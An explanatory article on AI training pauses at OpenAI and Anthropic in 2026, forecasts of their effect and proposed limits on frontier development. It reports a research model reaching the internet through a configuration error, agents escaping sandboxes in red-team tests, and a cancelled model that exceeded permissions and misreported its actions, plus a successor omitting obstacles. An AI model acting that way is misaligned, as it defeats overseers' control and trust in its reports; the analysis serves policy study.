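In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again. It resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

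This pause also restricted internal deployment, which would have slowed researchers who relied on the company's best coding agents. If every researcher had become 20% less productive (an invented figure), the company would have lost 2.2 days of research over the 11 days. Stopping an RL run could have delayed it by the full 11 days.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February but released a new version only after OpenAI told them of the danger, so the pause also made some software outside OpenAI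 safer.

OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model, at its developer conference at the end of September, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. A company can release a model during a development delay if the model has already been trained, so continued launches are poor evidence that training never stopped.

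### The cancelled model and its replacement

On 28 September, the day before the conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not always report its actions accurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

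The cancellation and the training pause overlapped but had different causes. OpenAI paused training because a research model had got out onto the internet, and it cancelled the release because of GPT-6.1 Astra's test results. It kept the base model (the model as it was after pretraining) for further training. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was built on that base model.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 47 days after training resumed. If it was at least as good as the cancelled model, the public waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a model that capable, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release the cancelled one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The delay therefore kept cheaper work from customers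 who wanted it, even if GPT-6 Astra could already do what they needed.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on the model's cybersecurity help, and admits that the model is less useful to security specialists than its predecessor, even for work the company permits. OpenAI also tested the model's behaviour and built a central system that can stop its tasks before letting more staff use it for coding. Any delay from these checks would also have slowed the company's research.

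| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of hold | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Stop to Astra work below the new security standard | Development delay | Astra work that met the standard |
| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Pause in RL on the latest models intended for release | Development delay, probably with some release delay | Pretraining, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
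| Until 28 August | Hold on the largest planned RL run | Development delay | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra without advanced security help for most users | Restricted function | Most other uses |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pause in RL and internal use of frontier models | Development delay | Sale of released models |
| 28 September | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Release delay, until an equally good model came out | Further training of the base model |
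| 17 November | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on security work | Restricted function | Most other uses |

### Whether the pauses show in public measures

GPT-6 Astra scored on or slightly above the trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which gave no sign that OpenAI had fallen behind. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150. On a trend of 14 to 15 points a year, the best model 392 days later should score between 165 and 166. Epoch AI at first gave GPT-6 Astra 167. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* now puts it at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

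The score is weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, because the expected effect is so small. At 15 points a year, two weeks without any progress would lower the score by about 0.6 points, and 11 days would lower it by about 0.5. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the actual effect was probably smaller. By comparison, Epoch AI revised GPT-6 Astra's score by a full point. The mix of tests can change the score even more, since Lee gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

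A delay can also change a model's release date without changing its score. If OpenAI had released the same model two weeks earlier, on 20 August, with a score of 167, the average gain since GPT-5 would have been 16.4 points a year instead of 15.8. Epoch AI's revision of the score to 166 lowers the average to 14.9, so the revision changes the apparent pace more than the two-week delay does.

The RL run that OpenAI put on hold until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have been the first model to show the effect of the delay. Epoch AI can score only models that outsiders can test, so its index has no score for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI publishes its own version of the index, but thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it has too few data points to show whether progress is on trend.

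The next public score rose faster than the trend. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was about level on Epoch AI's index with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That would be a gain of about eight points over GPT-6 Astra in 75 days, compared with about three on the trend. OpenAI had skipped a release, so improvements that might have come out in two steps came out in one. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that the pauses sped OpenAI up, and progress might have been faster still without them.

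Even a complete halt of about 11 weeks could go unnoticed, because the progress lost would equal only half the width of Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5. Records of when each training run started, stopped and resumed would be far better evidence, and an outside evaluator with access to the company could check them.

Much shorter delays can change which company leads. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on the testing company Artificial Analysis's overall index, and Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On that index, Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Carbon 60. If the September pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 11 days, OpenAI would otherwise have released it on 6 November, and it might have held first place for the three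 days before Fable 5.2 came out.

Other rankings put the models in a different order. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that the two companies' models tie at 62 if users run Fable 5.2 one step below its most expensive setting. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, place GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance. An 11-day delay could therefore lose OpenAI first place in some rankings but not others.

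### Two readings of the cancelled release

OpenAI's progress may have continued out of public view. The company had a newer Astra model than its customers did, kept the base model for more training, and resumed RL three days after confirming the cancellation. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that reach users, which suggests that a model could fail to meet it and still be useful inside the company. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. If one did, the cancellation widened the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models in the way Lifland fears.

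On the other reading, OpenAI rightly withheld a model that had failed its tests, and used the time to improve the next one. The faults would have mattered to customers. If an agent asked to update a company's accounts changes other records without permission and misreports what it did, staff may spend longer checking the work than the agent saved. Users therefore lost less than one would expect from the model's test scores alone. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate the problems, because withholding the model meant giving up a flagship launch.

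The evidence on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only partly supports this second reading. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. thezvi finds the new model "pretty misaligned" and says most feedback on it has been negative. Altman accepted that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. The published results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much it improved on the cancelled model.

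Both readings may be right. The reported faults are specific enough that withholding the model was probably justified, and the cancellation did not require OpenAI to stop learning from it. How far the gap widened depends mostly on whether OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6.1 Astra after 1 October. If they did, the company got help with its research from a model the public could not use. If the same faults made the model too risky or unreliable for internal work, OpenAI could not use it either.

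## Anthropic's delayed pretraining and its waiting period for research use

Anthropic also slowed part of its work in autumn 2026. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, its chief executive described four measures the company had taken that no law required. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause in AI development but argues that the industry should slow down enough to keep AI safe.

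Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) is exempt.

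| Measure | Kind of delay | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moved by at least six weeks | Development delay | Research, RL on existing models, sales |
| General release paused until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse | Release delay | Training, internal use, sale of models already released |
| Full internal deployment of one model postponed | Development delay, if researchers lack the model | Research with older models |
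| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research | Development delay, repeated for each such model | Safety work with the new model, all work with older ones |

### A training delay reported as a release delay

News reports soon confused the training delay with the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, opens by reporting that Anthropic was slowing the release of its next model, then correctly reports in the next sentence that the company had pushed back the model's training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes only a training delay.

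The six-week delay applies to the pretraining run due to start in January. That model did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not have released it in November under any rules. The release pause affects models that Anthropic has already trained, and it has no fixed length because it continues until the company's classifiers are better at flagging misuse. A reader who saw only Nolan's headline might wrongly think that a finished product was sitting unused for six weeks while research carried on.

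The release pause may have had little effect on customers by the end of November, because Claude Fable 5.2 had come out on the 9th. The Straits Times describes the pause as covering new frontier models in general, while Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a hold on some newer models. It is unclear how many of the three unreleased models that METR found in the autumn are still awaiting release.

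### What Anthropic did with the time

Amodei said the six weeks were for better protecting the new model's weights against theft and improving the model's alignment. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

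According to Nolan, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference (running finished models) to work indefinitely on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers could slow development for longer than the six weeks, because the employees may not return when pretraining starts.

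Anthropic decided on the delay at least 35 days before the essay, and before METR published its findings on 5 November about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Tech Trenches reports that the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to protect its weights. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

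### How forecasters estimated the delays

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has estimated how much later powerful AI would arrive under three of these policies: the six-week delay, the 14-day wait, and a longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, and a government agency could extend that period.

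In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports delays to two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is as good at AI research as the best people and so fully automates it. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. For the pretraining delay, he gives a single estimate for the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

| Policy | Milestone | Median delay | Pass-through |
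|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 1 |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 2 |
| 60 to 90 day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 0.7 to 1 |
| 60 to 90 day wait, kept throughout | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 |

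The pass-through figures are Lifland's delays divided by the 42-day pretraining delay or by the length of the wait. For white-collar work, the last row assumes that the 3.5-month delay corresponds to a 60-day wait and the 5-month delay to a 90-day wait.

#### What the model assumes

The AI Futures Model and *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* both use effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. If a better method lets a developer train an equally good model with half as many operations, each operation counts double, even without new chips.

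In the model, AI does more of the coding for AI research as it gets better. It also develops better "research taste", the model's term for skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that AI systems could improve at this skill much faster than people can. Better research makes the software more efficient, which makes the next AI more capable, and that AI speeds up research further. A policy delays a milestone by weakening part of this feedback loop.

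Lifland gives medians from wide distributions of model results and stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The range of 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work is only the range between medians, so it understates the uncertainty.

He also calls one of the model's assumptions generous, which is that the 60 to 90 day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI system. Congress had no such bill before it at the end of November, and Amodei's version covers only systems with significantly greater capabilities. A law that starts later or exempts small improvements would cause less delay. But Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

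The results depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters dispute. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop in which AI improves itself would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a waiting period would delay progress by less, and there would be less runaway progress to prevent.

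### Why a short wait delays progress more than a long postponement

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about five times as much or more. During the pretraining delay, Anthropic's researchers keep using their best models and testing ideas. The run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November, so the resulting model may be better than one trained on the original date.

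The main loss is that researchers get the new model later. If it would make their work 6% faster than existing models do, getting it 42 days late would lose them 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If it would make their work 20% faster, they would lose 8.4 days. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a six-week delay can lose researchers only a few days of work, and how the loss grows if the new model is much more capable. The calculation assumes that the new model arrives the full six weeks late and that Anthropic returns to its usual schedule for the model after it.

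A waiting period affects research every time a better model appears. Suppose that the extra research AI contributes doubles every *T* days. Researchers who can only use models at least *w* days old get this share of the extra:

2^(−*w*/*T*)

If the extra doubles every five months, or about 152 days, a 14-day wait leaves 2^(−14/152), or about 94%, of it. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, leaves about 71%. If the extra doubled every two months, the 14-day wait would leave about 85%.

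The wait slows research more as AI does more of the work. If AI adds as much research as the staff produce alone, the total pace is twice what it would be without AI. A 14-day wait lowers that multiple from 2 to 1.94 (3%), and a 75-day wait lowers it to 1.71 (about 14%). Once AI adds nine times as much as the staff, the multiple is 10, and the 14-day wait lowers it by about 6% and the 75-day wait by about 26%. The losses also compound, because slower research delays the next model, which researchers must then also wait to use.

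The total delay is much less than 14 days times the number of models, because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait. The delay would approach that figure only if the previous model were useless for research.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project says an advantage of such a rule is that it has the most effect when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when the group thinks the danger is greatest. If Naam is right and no such acceleration comes, the rule does little harm. The group had earlier suggested a wait of about nine months, and Lifland now welcomes 60 to 90 days as a start but wants it to be longer.

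#### Comparing a single delay with a standing rule

The 42 days of delayed pretraining happen once, while the 14-day wait recurs with each new frontier model. Dividing by 14 therefore counts only one of many waits, so the pass-through figures don't show that a day of waiting is 15 or 20 times as effective as a day of delayed pretraining.

If ten models triggered the wait before AI research is fully automated, Anthropic would have imposed 140 days of waiting to delay the milestone by 14 days. Pass-through per day of waiting would be 0.1, not far above the 0.05 to 0.07 for the pretraining delay. The number of models is invented, and the AI Futures Model's results don't imply a particular number because it applies the wait to a continuous stream of small improvements.

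The estimates are also for different outcomes. "Dangerous capabilities" may arrive at a different time from either of the two automation milestones. None of the figures is an estimate of how late the next Claude model will be. If its pretraining takes as long as planned and nothing makes up the time, it will be six weeks late, and pass-through to its release will be 1. Estimating the harm to patients from the pretraining delay would require knowing whether patients depend on that particular model or on general AI progress. On Lifland's estimate, general progress slips by two or three days, which is about 0.1 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a rate of 14 points a year.

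Lifland gives no estimates for the other two measures. The pause in general release has a pass-through of 1 for customers who need the newest Claude model, and probably close to zero for Anthropic's research. For the internal hold, pass-through to research depends on how many researchers lack the model and how much it would have helped them. If half of them lacked the model and each lost a tenth of their output as a result, pass-through would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, about the same as for the pretraining delay.

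All of these development figures are also for a developer at the frontier, and so far only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait. If OpenAI or Google reaches the same milestone on time without waiting, the wait delays only Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law binding every American developer could come much closer to producing the modelled delays than one company's experiment.

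### What the waiting period is meant to achieve

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. He wants people to have time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. An estimate of days lost does not measure that benefit. A wait that delayed no milestone could still be worthwhile if staff used it to discover that a model was sabotaging their research.

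The new 14-day waiting period is much longer than the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, but it is narrower because it restricts only capabilities research. An AI system trying to escape could do so while staff used it for an exempt task. Anthropic would need other safeguards to prevent that, and the postponed internal deployment may be one of them.

Waiting to use a model for research could also narrow the internal-public gap. If a company released a model to the public the day it finished training but waited 75 days to use it for capabilities research, the public would have a better model than the company's capabilities researchers during that time. The AI Futures Project calls this a negative internal-public gap and considers it helpful to society's ability to respond. Anthropic's measures do not currently have this effect because the company is also delaying general releases. After 14 days,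 its researchers can use a model for any purpose while customers are still waiting for it.

### Six weeks against competitors and China

Amodei described the six-week delay as very substantial. According to ABC News, he argued that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead, and about 12% of a 12-month lead.

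This is compatible with Lifland's two to three days, because a company can start one training run six weeks late, and fall behind a competitor for a time, even if its research has barely slowed. The top model on Epoch AI's index changes so often that a late model might never rank first. But Anthropic is unlikely to lose six weeks of its lead permanently, since the later run can include newer methods.

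The effect on the lead over China is probably even smaller. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months to Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap, because American companies often hold their best models internally while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Six weeks is about 15% of that roughly nine-month lead. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so if the next Claude model comes out late, they have to wait for it too.

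Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, as Nolan reports, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to ABC News. This suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a serious cost, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Slightly more than half of the day's gain came after early trading, which fits with purchases by such funds, though other investors may have taken time to react.

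Other factors also influenced the share price. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. The shares had also fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so large movements were not unusual. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the pretraining delay, so its cost should have been in the price before 30 November. The rise is therefore poor evidence of how investors valued six weeks of pretraining.

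### Whether anyone can check the dates

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that outsiders may not see the run begin. Anthropic announced both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start the run. The prospectus gives some reassurance, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes that the schedule did change, but the prospectus does not establish by how much.

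The dates Amodei gave are open to interpretation. A run planned for 20 November would be exactly six weeks late if it started on 1 January, while one planned for 1 November would be at least 61 days late if it started in January. A company could also measure the delay from a date it was already likely to miss for technical reasons, in which case safety would explain only part of the six weeks. This happens in many large projects and need not be dishonest.

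The 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Researchers may also apply what they learn from exempt work to capabilities research the same day. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but the essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which jobs used the model.

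The start of the 14 days is also hard to define. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the same problem with the group's nine-month proposal, since training has no obvious end point. For Mythos Preview, a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March if counted from the early version that staff used, but as late as 21 April if counted from the final one. The choice of starting point could therefore shift the end date by up to six weeks, three times the length of the wait.

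The rule also needs to specify how much a model must improve to "advance the frontier". If a gain as small as Claude Fable 5's on Epoch AI's index does not count, a company could improve its models in small steps and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that every step counts, so this loophole could make a real law much weaker than the modelled one.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could settle many of these questions. They could compare the planned and actual start of pretraining, examine which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days, and judge whether a sample of the exempt work was really about safety. Anthropic has promised such evaluators access similar to its employees'. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that AI companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual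 property. The access is also voluntary, so a company could reduce it if an evaluator's findings became inconvenient.

Amodei writes that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants a law that requires the longer wait and outside evaluators, and sets capability thresholds beyond which the government could block training or release. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, replied that such a law would rely too heavily on the regulator and favour established companies that can afford many lawyers. Tech Trenches similarly notes that Anthropic, whose stock market listing raised $81 billion, could bear the cost more easily than a company still trying to reach the frontier. The waiting period would burden the leading developers most, because a company whose models trail the frontier would not have to wait, but the testing and paperwork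 could still burden smaller companies more.

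## Proposed limits on training, compute and research

Proposals to slow the frontier by agreement predate any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's pauses. In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose the halt.

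No leading laboratory paused, and no government intervened. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The six-month pause would have ended that September, and nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before then, so users would have noticed little difference at first. Any effect would have appeared in the models of 2024.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so there was little to learn from them about how AI might go wrong. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a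 similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

### What piles up during a halt

During a halt to training, researchers can still find better methods through small experiments, and companies can still buy chips. When the halt ends, developers can use the new methods and extra chips all at once, and the best models may jump in ability. People in the field call this unused progress an "overhang".

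Suppose the frontier normally rises by 14 index points a year, training stops for six months, and developers then catch up completely within two months. Eight months after the halt begins, the best model is as good as it would have been without the halt. Models are weaker in the meantime, but they then improve by over nine points in two months, four times the usual pace. If the halt was meant to give people more time to prepare for the level of ability reached at eight months, it did not do so.

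Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. A limit on training leaves unused methods, a limit on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that researchers have not yet used. They argue that an overhang does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. A government could also avoid a sudden jump in progress by lifting the limit gradually or keeping it in place.

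*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a slowdown is hard to time because nobody can predict when extra time would be most valuable. Pausing too early might add no time to the critical period, or even shorten it. The essay favors limits that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a set rate or a tax whose rate can change.

### Three current designs

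The proposals of autumn 2026 differ mainly in what an inspector would have to measure.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it stops | What continues | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Computing power spent on AI research | Experiments and training above the cap | Sale and use of existing models, and some research | Presenting research as customer use, or renting chips elsewhere |
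| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Pretraining of models that predict better than the limit | RL, research and sales | Worsening the score without weakening the model |
| Capability threshold | Dangerous abilities, and the safeguards against them | Training or use of a model whose safeguards have fallen behind | Work on models below the threshold or judged safe | Running weak tests, or hiding abilities from them |

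#### A cap on research compute

A research cap limits the compute a company can use for training and experiments, but not for inference. AI Futures Project proposes a sequence of options that starts with a stricter measure, a temporary pause on improving any frontier model, including internal ones. It suggests that a government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference.

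A cap would allow some research to continue. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and training and 40% to serve customers, and a law limits the research share to 20%. Its researchers would have a third of their previous compute, while the capacity for customers would double. A limit on development could therefore make existing models cheaper and more widely available.

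The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version of the same shift. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. The government would intervene only if companies began this research, and would then give them incentives to move compute and staff from it to inference, new applications or safety work.

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer needs only an eighth as much after two years. A law that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations would then allow models as capable as those that needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations when it passed. To keep the same cap on ability, officials would have to halve the limit every eight months.

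A cap on research compute has an advantage over a cap on training runs because it also slows algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. The cap cannot stop this progress, because researchers can still think of ideas, read what others publish and choose their experiments more carefully, and AI systems may help them get more from each experiment. The cap would therefore have to tighten over time to have the same effect.

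Research is also hard to distinguish from inference. On a chip, reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, because in both cases a model is working through tasks. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know who requested the answers and how they were used. A rule requiring a minimum amount of inference for outside customers would be easier to check, because customers' bills and traffic leave records.

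No government could impose such a cap quickly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

#### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on what a model has learned, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. His OpenAI essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree not to exceed a certain level, measured by perplexity and other indicators, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

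Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over the text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

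| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

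The table helps explain his choice of measure. Developers did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and each generation of benchmarks became too easy within a few years, whereas perplexity has remained useful since GPT-2. Pachocki fears that AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics, and that alignment work would not keep up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the proposal, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

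Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its figures on its internal code, which outsiders do not normally see. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower.

Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total loss of 800. Another model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens, so its average loss is 800/1,300, or about 0.62. If the minimum allowed average were 0.68, the second model would violate it but the first would not.

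*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* fixes this problem by multiplying each model's average loss by its number of tokens to get the total, then converting the totals to a common scale. In the example, dividing both totals by 1,000 gives 0.80 for each. Laboratories would still need a shared set of test data. Microsoft took a step towards this when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819. The two companies use the same tokens, so the figure needed no conversion.

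Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but a developer might find subtler ones, such as using unusual training data or a different training objective. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and run extra training to bring out any hidden ability.

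A model can also score badly because it is too confident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time but always claims 99% certainty has an average loss of about 0.47, while a model that is right 85% of the time and claims 85% certainty has a loss of about 0.42. A developer could exploit this by making a capable model overconfident, which would raise its perplexity above the limit without making its answers worse.

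The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A change in how OpenAI divides text may hide some improvement. In that time, OpenAI turned a chatbot into a system that could reason through long problems. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

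Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that RL could turn one of today's pretrained models into a fully automated AI researcher. Such a system could build better systems without breaking the limit. They also warn that unused pretraining methods would accumulate, and that a spy or a company that abandoned the agreement could exploit them at once. They would like to add a limit on research into pretraining methods.

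Even so, they support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party decides who has complied, because an incomplete limit would still slow capabilities somewhat and companies could improve the rule once they had agreed to it. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he would rather limit research compute.

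#### Thresholds that depend on safety

Amodei wants a government to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds if safety and security have not improved to match. Karnofsky (2024) calls this an "if-then commitment" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed rules of this kind for themselves by December 2024, and Amodei would make such rules law.

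Amodei prefers this to a halt because he believes the risk depends on how people build AI. He argues that developers can make the risk very small with good choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so great. A threshold rewards work on safety by letting a developer continue as soon as its safeguards are good enough, whereas a compute cap binds careful and careless companies equally.

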